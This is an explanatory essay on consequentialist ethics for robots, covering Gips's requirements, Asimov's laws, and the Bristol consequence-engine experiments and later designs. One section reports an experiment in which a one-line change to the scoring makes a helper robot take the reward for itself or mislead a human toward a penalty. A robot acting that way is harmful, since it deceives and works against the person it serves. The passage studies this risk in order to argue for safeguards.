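# Consequentialist ethics and robot behaviour toward people: what has to be added before the theory can guide a machine

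## What consequentialism says and what a robot needs to be told

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on the value of outcomes. Its best-known member is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For a utilitarian, the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone it affects, and each person counts equally.

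Philosophers built consequentialist theories to judge what people do. Since the early 1990s, a small number of computer scientists and roboticists have asked whether these theories could also govern machines that work among people, such as robots that deliver parcels or remind patients to take their medicine. Such a machine needs a list of possible acts, a forecast of each act's consequences, a measure of good and harm, and a way to choose. Consequentialism, as philosophers usually state it, supplies only part of this.

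### A ranking and a link

The first part of a consequentialist theory ranks outcomes from worse to better, and the second links that ranking to action. In one formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome.

The link is short, so most of a consequentialist theory's content is in its ranking of outcomes. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a theory that looks very unlike consequentialism: God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments, and acts are right when they accord with God's will. Anyone can recast this theory in consequentialist form by keeping the link and giving the ranking of outcomes the role the Commandments had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives three more familiar rankings. One person thinks the whole point of morality is to spread happiness and relieve suffering, another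 to create as much freedom as possible, and a third to secure the survival of the species. All three are consequentialists, and they could disagree about nearly every practical question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* shows how little the bare definition rules out with the example of a consequentialist theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Philosophers can ignore this theory because nobody holds it, but an engineer can't entirely ignore the problem it illustrates. The instruction "Do whatever has the best outcome" is empty until someone supplies a ranking of outcomes, and a robot will pursue a silly ranking as readily as a sensible one.

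### Where the versions part

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classical utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of them are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some claims and drop others. Four of the resulting choices matter a good deal for a machine.

A robot needs to be told what makes an outcome good. Bentham's answer was pleasure and the absence of pain, and he accepted the implication that a trivial game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives people all the pleasure of friendship and achievement without any real friends or achievements. Most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Preference utilitarians therefore measure an outcome by how far people get what they want. This answers Nozick's objection, but people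 want odd things, sometimes by mistake. A drinker may want the liquid in a glass because he thinks it is beer when it is acid. Other consequentialists keep a list of goods. Railton (1984) proposes happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, each with a weight.

Suppose a care robot's patient refuses a pill. If only pleasure and pain count, the refusal matters only because further nagging would cause discomfort and a missed dose might cause suffering. If preferences count, the refusal is itself evidence about what would be good, unless it rests on a mistake. If the theory recognises several goods, including autonomy, respecting the refusal is one good to weigh against the patient's happiness, and someone has to decide how much weight it gets.

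Next comes the question of which outcomes count, the actual ones or the ones to be expected. Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, and the bus crashes in a freak accident. If actual outcomes settle rightness, Alice acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly. Many consequentialists would rather judge an act by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

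EV(act) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

An act with a nine-in-ten chance of an outcome worth 10 and a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth −50 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. A robot never knows the actual outcomes when it selects an act, so any robot that calculates at all has to work from predictions. That still leaves open whose predictions matter. The encyclopedia describes a father, Bob, who doesn't notice that the hamburger he feeds his children is rotten, but would have noticed if he had paid attention. Bob did something wrong if foreseeable consequences count, but not if only foreseen ones do. If a robot makes a similar mistake because it lacks a sensor, the fault may lie with whoever left the sensor out.

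Consequentialists also disagree about whether to assess acts one at a time or through rules. Act consequentialists judge each act by its own outcome. Rule consequentialists consider an act right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcomes. To test a rule, it is better to ask what would happen if everyone were *permitted* to do something than what would happen if everyone did it. For example, the species would die out if everyone had no children, but it is hardly wrong to have none, because enough people would still have children if everyone were permitted not to.

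Finally, consequentialist theories differ on whether an act must be the best available to be right. Under a maximising theory, it is wrong to buy a $100 pair of shoes when the money could save a life through a charity. Under a satisficing theory, an act only has to do enough good. Scalar theories drop the line between right and wrong and only rank acts, so that giving $1,000 is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000. The scalar view has attractions as an account of human morality, but an engineer who adopted it would still have to decide how the robot should use the ranking to choose an act.

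In rival theories, right and wrong do not depend on outcomes. Duty-based, or deontological, theories hold that some acts are right or wrong in themselves. A deontologist can condemn a broken promise simply because it was a promise, without pointing, as a utilitarian would, to the people it upsets. Bernard Gert's version has ten moral rules, including "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Virtue-based theories, which go back to Plato and Aristotle, start with what sort of person to be and then consider what to do.

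### A test for acts and a way of choosing them

An old complaint against utilitarianism is that nobody could follow it, because nobody can work out all the effects of every possible act on every person for all time. Consequentialists have a standard reply, which matters a good deal when the agent is a machine.

The reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is the set of steps an agent uses to choose an act. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) sets out a full calculation: add up the good and bad tendencies of the act for each person affected, then add across people and see which total is greater. But Bentham then says that no one should expect this process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", though it may "be always kept in view". The Stanford Encyclopedia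 of Philosophy gives golf as a parallel, since the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but golfers don't compute forces before they swing.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, gave the distinction its modern form in response to critics who argued that the theory is false because it is hard to apply. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What do we expect of act-utilitarianism?"), sets out their arguments at length. One is that a bystander who stops to compare the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has in effect chosen not to rescue him. Worse, calculating is itself an act, so someone choosing between A and B can also choose C, which is to calculate, and then D, which is to weigh up A, B and C, and so on without end.

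Bales answers that both arguments count only against using the theory as a method of deciding, which is logically independent of its account of what makes acts right. Someone in a burning building who stopped to work out from Newton's laws whether a jump would be fatal would burn to death, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are false or useless. With a true criterion of rightness, people at least know what to look for and can test their rules of thumb against it. Bales admits to not knowing how an act-utilitarian can tell in every case which act will do the most good, and recommends looking at what has worked before.

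Railton makes the same argument from the agent's point of view. Railton calls the view that one should always try to work out which act would do most good, and then do it, "subjective consequentialism". "Objective consequentialism" is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do most good, however the agent arrives at it. A "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the objective standard but isn't committed to any particular way of thinking. Such a person cultivates a habit of acting fast in emergencies, knowing that it will sometimes lead to the wrong act, because stopping to deliberate would do so more often. Settled habits also avoid the endless regress, since one can learn to spend more time on important decisions and less on trivial ones. Railton answers the charge that this is too vague to guide anyone by saying that the criterion is perfectly definite, and that which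 way of deciding serves it best is "an empirical question (though not an easy one)".

Consequentialists can defend their theory by saying that it gives a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure. This defence seems right, but it leaves much of a robot designer's problem unsolved. A person who stops calculating consequences can still rely on habits, training and moral intuitions. A robot has only what its designers and its training have given it, and it can't act on a criterion of rightness alone, even a true one, so somebody has to supply the decision procedure as well.

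A designer can accept consequentialism as a standard without building a robot that computes consequences, since a fixed set of rules might do better by the same standard. Hooker notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that the simplest and most obvious act-consequentialism combines its criterion of rightness with a matching everyday decision procedure. But the criterion can be accepted without that procedure, and Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a procedure in which rules dominate. Some of the reasons against calculating apply only to people. Railton mentions a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he thinks about asking for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentrating. Machines have no obvious equivalent of either problem, but they do run short of time and make bad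 forecasts, so how much they should calculate depends largely on how fast and accurate they are.

In practice, the consequentialist standard for judging actions tends to be used as a method for choosing them. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) repeats Bentham's caveat that the principle is not a method of decision, but a few lines later gives the consequentialist machine a utility function, which scores outcomes, and has it choose the acts that attempt to maximise the score.

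### The four requirements

The program that runs a robot, its controller, usually works at three levels. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, give the example of a delivery robot. Its long-term goal, at the top level, is to deliver a package to room 221. The controller breaks this goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. It then turns each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist joint. The levels differ in how abstract they are and how much time they span. Not every robot has all three, and some simple designs have only the bottom one.

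Nothing in this arrangement is about right and wrong. The controller can pursue the delivery perfectly well and open the door into somebody's face. What would it take to make the robot choose as a consequentialist would? The computer scientist James Gips gave an answer at a 1991 workshop. According to Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, four abilities would let it do so:

1. describing how things stand around it;
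2. drawing up a list of acts it might perform;
3. predicting what each of those acts would lead to;
4. evaluating each predicted situation, that is, judging how good or desirable it is.

The robot then looks for the action that leads to the best situation. Gips acknowledges the "extreme difficulty" of the third item, but holds that the fourth is the system's ethical component.

That division of labour is fair, but the fourth item, scoring, affects the others. No moral theory specifies a camera or a map format, but if the scoring gives weight to a patient's autonomy, the description has to record that the patient said no. A robot that logs only positions and temperatures can't take that refusal into account.

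Moral theory offers almost no guidance on the second item, the list of possible acts. Philosophers write of "the acts available to the agent" as if someone had already drawn up the list. Vanderelst and Winfield think simple methods of generating it can work while robots can do only a few things. An earlier wheeled robot, for instance, chose among a set of points that it could reach. Listing the options gets harder as robots gain joints and tools. The list also matters morally, because a robot can't choose an option that isn't on it. In the case of the door, the best act might be to call out a warning first, and a generator that proposes only movements will miss it.

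Prediction, the third item, belongs to physics, psychology and engineering. Consequentialism makes everything depend on it and contributes nothing to it.

So the theory contributes only to the fourth item, evaluation, and to the choice that follows. Under utilitarianism, the robot finds the welfare of each person in each predicted situation, counts everyone equally, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. But utilitarianism does not specify how a robot should determine welfare from a situation, and its rival versions define welfare differently. Gips calls this "a tremendous problem of measurement", because the quantities must be ones that can be added, or at least compared, across people. Some consequentialists also reject equal counting and, for example, give more weight to people who are worse off.

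What consequentialism recommends depends on which outcomes are counted as good. Bench-Capon shows this with a toy world modelled on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent either works, which builds up a stock of food, or plays, which is pleasant. In winter an agent that played has no food and must ask a worker for some, and dies if the worker refuses. The moral of the fable is that one ought to work, but scoring outcomes by pleasure doesn't reliably give that answer. Bench-Capon concedes that on a strictly hedonistic reckoning the community should perhaps prefer a short and merry life to a long dull one. To get the expected answer, Bench-Capon ranks outcomes by the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food and survival before self-fulfilment.

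Both analyses are consequentialist, and they use the same acts and predictions. They differ only in the evaluation, which the designer changed because they could see that the first answer was wrong by some standard outside the calculation. Bench-Capon acknowledges that the designer is responsible for choosing both the utility function and the way the machine calculates consequences.

### Laws written for robots

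If the general theory leaves this much open, one might start instead from rules that somebody wrote with robots in mind. The obvious candidates come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in a story of 1942:

- **First Law.** A robot may not injure a human being, and may not by its inaction let a human being come to harm.
- **Second Law.** A robot must obey the orders human beings give it, except where these would conflict with the First Law.
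- **Third Law.** A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws for a demonstration in which one humanoid robot predicted and scored the outcomes of its own possible movements, while a second robot stood in for a human. They acknowledge that fiction might seem an inappropriate starting point, but they chose the laws because Asimov wrote them specifically to control how robots act and interact with people, whereas utilitarianism and the other general consequentialist theories were not designed for robots. They give the laws no special status and do not expect them to suit every practical application, or perhaps any.

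Asimov's laws of robotics settle questions that utilitarianism leaves open. They put avoiding harm to humans first, treat obedience as a separate concern, and rank the robot's own survival last. A utilitarian can reach views on all three, but only by estimating at length how obedient or self-sacrificing robots would affect total welfare.

Asimov devised his laws of robotics for stories, and in many of them the laws have unexpected results. Their being written for robots is therefore no evidence that they work. Gips rejects them as "laws for slaves" and wants robots that behave more like ethical people. The machine-ethics researchers Michael and Susan Anderson rejected them because the laws can conflict, and proposed four medical duties whose order of priority could change from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield reasonably reply that the same flexibility would solve the problem for Asimov's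 laws too.

The contrast is also narrower than it first appears, because the First Law is largely about outcomes. A robot that must not allow harm through inaction has to foresee harm, compare what happens if it steps in with what happens if it doesn't, and have a working definition of harm. It therefore has to meet all four of Gips's requirements. Vanderelst and Winfield treat the laws as one of many sets of consequentialist rules that their design could hold. For their purposes, the laws add to utilitarianism by partly filling in the fourth requirement. They set an order of priority but leave the programmer to define "harm".

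Although consequentialism can seem too general to guide a robot, Alan Winfield also considers it the easiest moral theory to build into one. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he writes that a great advantage of consequences is that they can be estimated, which his robot does with an internal simulation he calls a consequence engine. He thinks it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duty-based or virtue-based ethics. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, gave a limited endorsement. Almost any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that considers them is attending to one kind of moral consideration, but it does not follow that the robot can pick the right act all things considered.

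Winfield's claim about duty-based ethics looks too strong. Gips thought duty-based theories offered more hope than consequentialist ones because of the measurement problem, although conflicts between duties would be hard to resolve. In 2019 Bench-Capon reported that machines built on duties were about as familiar as machines built on consequences, and that only virtue ethics had few or no examples. However, these machines use a thin version of duty, in which the designer picks the rules and the machine follows them.

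Winfield's two positions are consistent. Estimating consequences is the third of Gips's items, and a simulator makes it tractable in simple surroundings. The complaint that utilitarianism was not made for robots applies mainly to the fourth. Vanderelst and Winfield state both conditions when they ask whether their design could be used outside the laboratory. It must be possible to specify how the desirability of an act follows from its predicted outcome, and to predict the outcome in enough detail to apply that specification. They expect both conditions to be easier to meet in a narrow job, because it is simpler to say what makes a good driver than a good person.

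Vanderelst and Winfield's worked example is a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine, following a rule from the Andersons. If the patient refuses, the robot keeps reminding them unless the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it both fall below a set threshold. Vanderelst and Winfield say that putting this in terms of consequences is trivial, and that predicting the consequences is less trivial but feasible, since a health worker or a database can supply the figures for benefit and harm. The robot then has everything it needs, because one person has estimated the harm and another has decided how much harm is enough to override a refusal.

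## A robot that simulates the outcomes of its acts

A robot that moves among people has to work out on the spot what will happen if, for example, it turns left just as somebody walks toward a hole in the floor. It can't look this up, the way a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine can look up the harm of a missed dose. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried to solve this problem by giving the robot a simulator. Between 2014 and 2018 they tested the idea on small robots, with other robots standing in for humans. This is early work and the dangers were imaginary, but it is worth studying closely because the group had to spell out every step of a consequentialist decision, ran the result on physical machines, and published the failures.

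### One pass through the engine

The simulator is the core of what Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, call a consequence engine. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each of its possible next acts and scores the results. One pass goes like this:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. The engine takes one act from the list of things the robot could do next.
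3. It simulates the robot doing that while everyone else carries on as before.
4. An evaluator gives the simulated result a danger score for the robot and another for each human.
5. The engine returns to step 2 until it has simulated every act on the list.
6. A short set of rules, the "safety/ethical logic", filters the acts by their scores, and the engine passes the result to the robot's controller.

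The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can do its ordinary job without it. Vanderelst and Winfield, who call their version the Ethical Layer, give several reasons for keeping it separate. It can check an act just before the robot carries it out, engineers can inspect it on its own, and they can swap one set of rules for another when the robot changes jobs. Vanderelst and Winfield add that different users might prefer different settings. A utilitarian should be wary of that idea, since an owner's preferences don't change how much a bystander counts.

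A robot could also predict outcomes by association, using a stored table of acts and their usual results. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this to need less computing than simulation, but a simulation can predict correctly in a situation the robot has never met.

Besides blocking bad acts, the engine can make the robot leave its own task to help someone, such as a person walking toward a hole. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe an older design, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoes an attack that would break the laws of war. A veto would not help the person walking toward the hole, because it can stop an act but can't start one.

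### Four acts and a hole

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example. A robot and a human are both heading for a hole that could seriously hurt either of them. The robot can stand still, go straight ahead, or veer left or right. Danger scores run from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision. If the robot veers right, it will probably bump into the human before she reaches the hole.

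| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Sum | Sum if the collision scores 7 for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that counted only the danger to itself would turn left or stand still, and the human would fall in. Winfield and colleagues wrote a rule that puts the human first. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the human. Here the robot goes right, because 4 is the lowest score in the human's column.

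An equal-weight sum of the two scores gives the same answer, since 8 is the lowest total. The two methods can give different answers when the collision is more dangerous to the robot. If the robot carries delicate equipment and the collision scores 7 for it instead of 4, the rescue adds up to 11 and standing still to 10, so a robot that minimised the sum would let the human fall. The human-first rule still picks the rescue, and would do so even if the collision destroyed the robot. With the original scores, a weighted sum picks the rescue only if w, the weight on danger to the robot relative to danger to the human, is less than 1.5 (4 + 4w < 10).

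Utilitarians count welfare, so if a robot has none, damage to it matters only through its effects on people, such as the repair bill or the harm to patients who have to do without it. Those effects will usually be small next to a person's life, so in this example a utilitarian would choose the human-first rule over the equal-weight sum. A utilitarian could still reject the rule when the risk to the person is small. The rule would require the robot to wreck itself to bring the human's score down from 5 to 4, even though that difference might be only an error in the simulation. A utilitarian would also consider how the wreck would affect other people.

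The rule as written also does not fully implement strict priority. If two acts are equally good for the human but one destroys the robot, the rule outputs both, although the robot's safety should break the tie.

Winfield and colleagues think the rule matches Asimov's First Law "remarkably well", because the robot avoids hitting people except to save them from something worse. They do not claim an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

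### The wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and had only a simple program for driving forward and avoiding obstacles. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on a side, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A's software contained the hole's location, but H could not detect the hole.

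The simulator ran on a laptop linked to A by WiFi because A's onboard computer was too weak. According to Winfield's lecture slides (2015), the engine ran twice a second and the simulator worked at about 600 times real time, so each half-second pass could cover about 300 seconds of simulated events. Looking 10 seconds ahead, the engine could therefore simulate about 30 acts. The designers listed the possible acts by laying a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre around the hole and the goal. Each point was a place A could drive to, and some were inside the hole.

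In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. A went round the hole every time. In the second trial H drove straight for the hole. In every run A left its route and cut H off, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole. A then went on to its goal.

The success was partly due to a shortcut. In the worked example, the rescue scores highest purely because of its outcome. In the physical robot, the designers added a second scoring function that favoured moves toward H when the simulation showed H in danger. They say that this wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much faster. It amounts to a rule of thumb, "go to whoever is in danger", inside what looks like a pure calculation of outcomes. The rule worked well in this arena but would be a bad one for a robot that might startle somebody on a ladder.

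The third trial added a second proxy human, H2, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, in the blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*). A had enough time to save one of them even in those 14 runs. The videos show that A sometimes does what Winfield calls dithering. It sets off toward one proxy human, turns toward the other almost at once, and reaches neither in time.

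A dithers because the engine rescores all the acts every half second and the controller keeps no record of what A was just doing. When the two rescues score almost the same, a small change in position is enough to reverse their order. Each simulation also appears to assume that A will carry the act through, when in fact A may turn round half a second later. The engine therefore predicts that either rescue would succeed, but A completes neither. Most of the successes came when the engine happened to detect danger to one robot slightly before the other. A then got far enough to finish the first rescue, and occasionally had time for the second.

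Under consequentialism, if saving H and saving H2 are equally good, either is right and saving neither is wrong. A had a reasonable ranking but failed because its decision procedure recalculated too readily. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had already described a remedy in the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot faced with an exact tie picks one option at random and sticks to it.

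### Asimov's laws on a humanoid

In the next version, two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, replaced the e-pucks. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, marked two places in an arena and designated one as dangerous. The Nao playing the human walked at up to 3 cm a second and the ethical robot at up to 8, which gave the ethical robot a fair chance of blocking the other's path.

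The engine ran about once a second and considered far fewer acts than before. The robot inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which place she was heading for, and projected a straight line to it. It could then go to either of the two places or to one of three points along that line. Dennis and Fisher note that the part of the robot that generates these options must already be using ethical considerations. The three points on the human's path are among the options only because somebody foresaw that the robot might need to block her.

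The engine scored each simulated ending by how far each robot finished from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres, and a higher score is better. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm, and it hardly changes beyond a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar behaviour.

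A human with a score above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm, counted as out of danger. In the 2016 version, if the human was out of danger and had given no order, the engine added her score to the robot's. Otherwise, only her score counted. When there is no order, an outcome therefore totals more than 0.75 if she is out of danger and 0.75 or less if she is in danger, so the robot's own score can never outweigh her safety.

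Once she is more than 36 cm from the danger, the robot's safety counts as much as hers. Suppose one act leaves her 37 cm from the danger and the robot far away, for a total of about 1.77. Another leaves her a metre away and the robot at 35 cm, for a total of about 1.73. The robot chooses the first act because its total is higher. Whether this is acceptable depends entirely on whether 36 cm is a safe distance.

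The two versions handled obedience differently. In the 2016 version, an order removed the robot's own safety from the sum. If the human was standing still, every option then scored the same, so the engine did not intervene and the robot carried out the order by default. The published version counts obedience as a human preference, worth 1 if the robot obeys and −1 if it doesn't, which is closer to how a preference utilitarian would handle an order.

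The engine overrode the controller only when the options' scores differed enough. In 2016 the best option had to score more than 0.2 above the worst. In the published version the best option had to score at least 0.2 above the next best, so that noise in the scores would not make the robot switch back and forth.

Four experiments tested the order of the laws, with the same code throughout:

- **Self-preservation.** The robot's initial goal was the dangerous place, the human stood still and nobody gave an order. The robot went to the safe place instead.
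- **Obedience.** The human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous place, and it went.
- **Human safety.** The human walked toward the danger. The robot left its route, stopped her by getting in her way, and then continued to its goal. To do this it had to go closer to the danger than she did.
- **Human safety against an order.** The human ordered the robot to go to one place and then walked toward the other, which was dangerous. The robot disobeyed, stopped her, and then carried out the order.

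In another version of the last experiment, the human's destination was safe and the robot's was dangerous. The robot obeyed, which suggests that it had disobeyed before only because of the danger to the human. These results are clear, but the experiments involved only two destinations and a handful of runs.

### What the engine assumes about people

All of these predictions rest on a very simple model of human beings. The published Nao version assumes that the human walks in a straight line to her goal, is less safe the closer she is to the danger, stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and prefers the robot to follow her orders. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that modelling the human may be the hardest part of the design. They hope that a robot with a narrow job will need only a limited model of the person, and mention a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is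 while it lifts her out of bed.

Simple models can work well when a robot only has to predict collisions. In one experiment, a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor among five others that moved at random. It assumed each of them would keep its speed and direction unless something blocked it. According to Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots*, the "danger ratio", which reflects how often another robot came too close, fell from about 20% to zero on average, but the robot took a slightly longer route and had to run 8 to 10 simulations at each step.

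The same assumption can fail when the other party is also making predictions. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes five runs in which two robots with identical engines approached each other. They passed without trouble in four. In the fifth, each robot predicted that the other would go straight on, and both turned into each other's path at the same moment. They then briefly blocked each other, as people sometimes do on pavements, before getting past.

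Winfield also describes a version in which the robot calls out "danger!" before it intervenes. If the human replies "ok, understood", the engine reclassifies her from "irresponsible" to "responsible", and the robot lets her walk on. This small change to the program matters a great deal morally, because it lets an informed person decide for herself, whereas the robots in the earlier experiments blocked anyone who approached the danger, whatever her reasons. A utilitarian could defend the change by arguing that informed people are usually good judges of their own interests, but the danger scores alone would not have produced it. The designers had to add a new act, a new fact about the human, and a rule connecting the two.

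Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can cover ethical concerns in general. It is good at predicting collisions, but they argue that it isn't effective at establishing risks to someone's free will, and that simulating the flow of information is unlikely to be enough to judge risks to privacy within a family. They propose that a robot should use different methods of prediction for different ethical concerns, with a separate component to decide between them.

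### Two people, one sum

When Vanderelst and Winfield put a second human in the Nao arena, the robot failed in a way they had not foreseen. Both places were now dangerous, and one human walked toward each. They left the Ethical Layer's code unchanged because it could already handle several humans by adding up their scores. They thought it would be reasonable to save the person closest to danger first and then try to save the other, but the robot went to the person furthest from danger. When they varied the walking speeds, it saved the slower human each time. They accept that one could regard this behaviour as unethical.

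Some invented distances show how this can happen. Suppose the robot could stop the faster human 30 cm from danger, for a score of 0.62, or the slower one a metre from danger, for a score of almost 1. The human it doesn't stop reaches the danger and scores 0.08. Stopping the faster human gives a total of 0.70 and stopping the slower one gives 1.08, so the robot goes to the slower one. If the formula applies as written, the total of 1.08 is also above the 0.75 threshold, so the engine would classify this outcome as one in which nobody is in danger, although one of the two humans has come to harm.

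The list of acts is at least as much at fault as addition. If there was time, saving the faster human and then the slower one would have had the highest total, but the engine never scored that plan because it evaluated one act at a time. And if the robot could save only one person, choosing the person it could stop well clear of the danger would be defensible.

The humanoid also dithered, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". He reports five runs in which it started midway between the two dangers. In three of them, it set off toward one human and then switched to the other.

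### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gave a helper robot the same kind of engine and had it assist a second Nao, again playing a human, in a guessing game. The human walks to one of two buttons. One brings a reward and the other a penalty, and only the helper has data on which is which. The helper can walk to either button, point at either, or do nothing. When the engine scored outcomes by how well the human did, the helper pointed out the right button whenever she headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code. When the engine scored outcomes by the helper's own result, the helper went for the reward itself. When the engine used the negative of the human's score, the helper directed her to the wrong button whenever she headed for the right one.

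The prediction machinery stayed the same throughout, which supports Gips's view that evaluation is the ethical component. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed. Winfield used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but by 2018 he seriously doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, as he explains in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. The risk may extend beyond ethical robots, because a robot that predicts people's movements only to avoid hitting them would give a malicious programmer much of the same machinery.

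### Later designs

In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulation but rebuilt much of the system around it, as described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They added a planner, which produces new plans when inaction would put someone at risk, and a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box. They also wrote the ethical decision as explicit logical rules, because a decision based on a numerical score is often hard to explain. Such rules are also suited to formal verification, which *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) had already explored for the consequence engine.

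Winfield has also proposed using the engine to explain a robot's behaviour to its user. Someone living with a care robot might ask, "What would you do if I fell down?" The robot would simulate the fall, find the act it would choose, and describe it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) extends the idea to robots that tell each other about acts they have simulated.

Other recent designs simplify the decision. The governor in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) estimates the risk of a robot arm's task from a description in words. If the risk is below a fixed threshold, the arm carries on. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose. This rule makes sense when the arm itself is the main source of danger. But the governor doesn't compare alternatives, and in the hole example the human falls if the robot stands still.

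Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, go the other way and ask for more than the consequence engine offered. Their complaint is that consequence engines judge single acts or short plans, so a run of acts that each look acceptable can add up to something unacceptable. They want to score the whole course of behaviour. Each norm, such as keeping a safe distance, gets a number φ that is negative when the robot violates the norm, and more negative the worse the violation. The deviation at any moment is the weighted sum of the violations:

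Ψ = α₁ · max(0, −φ₁) + α₂ · max(0, −φ₂) + …

Because of the max, keeping one norm by a wide margin does not offset breaking another. Batzorig and colleagues call the discounted total over time "mechanical guilt", a running count of violations that a human overseer can inspect. The robot then maximises its expected task reward minus β times the deviation over a chosen horizon, again with later moments counting for less. They prove that raising β never increases the expected guilt of the best policy. With any finite β, though, a large enough reward can still outweigh a violation, so the norms act as penalties rather than strict constraints.

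Scoring whole courses of behaviour could in principle fix both two-person failures, because the robot could then evaluate the plan "save one, then the other". The simplest form of the framework would not fix them, because it scores only the current step and penalises large departures from what the robot was about to do, and a rescue is often a large departure.

The tests so far are small simulations, and none involves a rescue. In the main one, four agents cross a shared space to reach their own goals, over 200 runs. Without regulation, they came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. When each agent followed only norms about its own behaviour, this fell to 17.9%. Norms covering pairs of agents cut it to 3.1%, and a further norm for the group cut it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Batzorig and colleagues say that large-scale trials on physical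 robots and a direct comparison with ethical governors still need to be done. They also assume that somebody can write down the norms in advance.

### What the designers had to supply

Consequentialism requires the act with the best outcome. Before the Bristol robots could do anything with that instruction, their designers also had to decide:

- which acts to simulate: about 30 points on a grid for the e-puck, and at most five destinations for the Nao;
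- how people behave, which came down to walking in a straight line and stopping for obstacles;
- how far ahead to look and how often to start again;
- what counts as harm, namely ending up too close to one marked place;
- whose safety comes first, and at what level a person counts as safe;
- how large a difference in scores justifies overriding the controller;
- what the robot does when the engine finds nothing to choose between its options, which is to carry on with its task or its orders.

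Winfield and his colleagues gave the robot no rule for choosing between two people in danger. Winfield says they wanted to see what it would do in a balanced dilemma, and they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

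## How far ahead a robot can foresee the effects of its acts

The Bristol robots scored one act at a time, looking about ten seconds ahead. The obvious fix is to let them plan several acts in a row. Consequentialism, as usually understood, requires much more, because it counts every effect of an act, however distant. No robot can take all those effects as input, and limited computing time is the most obvious reason, but not the only one.

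### The cost of planning ahead

If the wheeled robot had to plan ten acts in a row, with 30 options at each step, there would be 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. Its engine scored about 60 acts a second, and at that rate scoring every sequence would take roughly 310,000 years. A computer a million times faster would still need nearly four months, and an eleventh step would multiply the time by 30.

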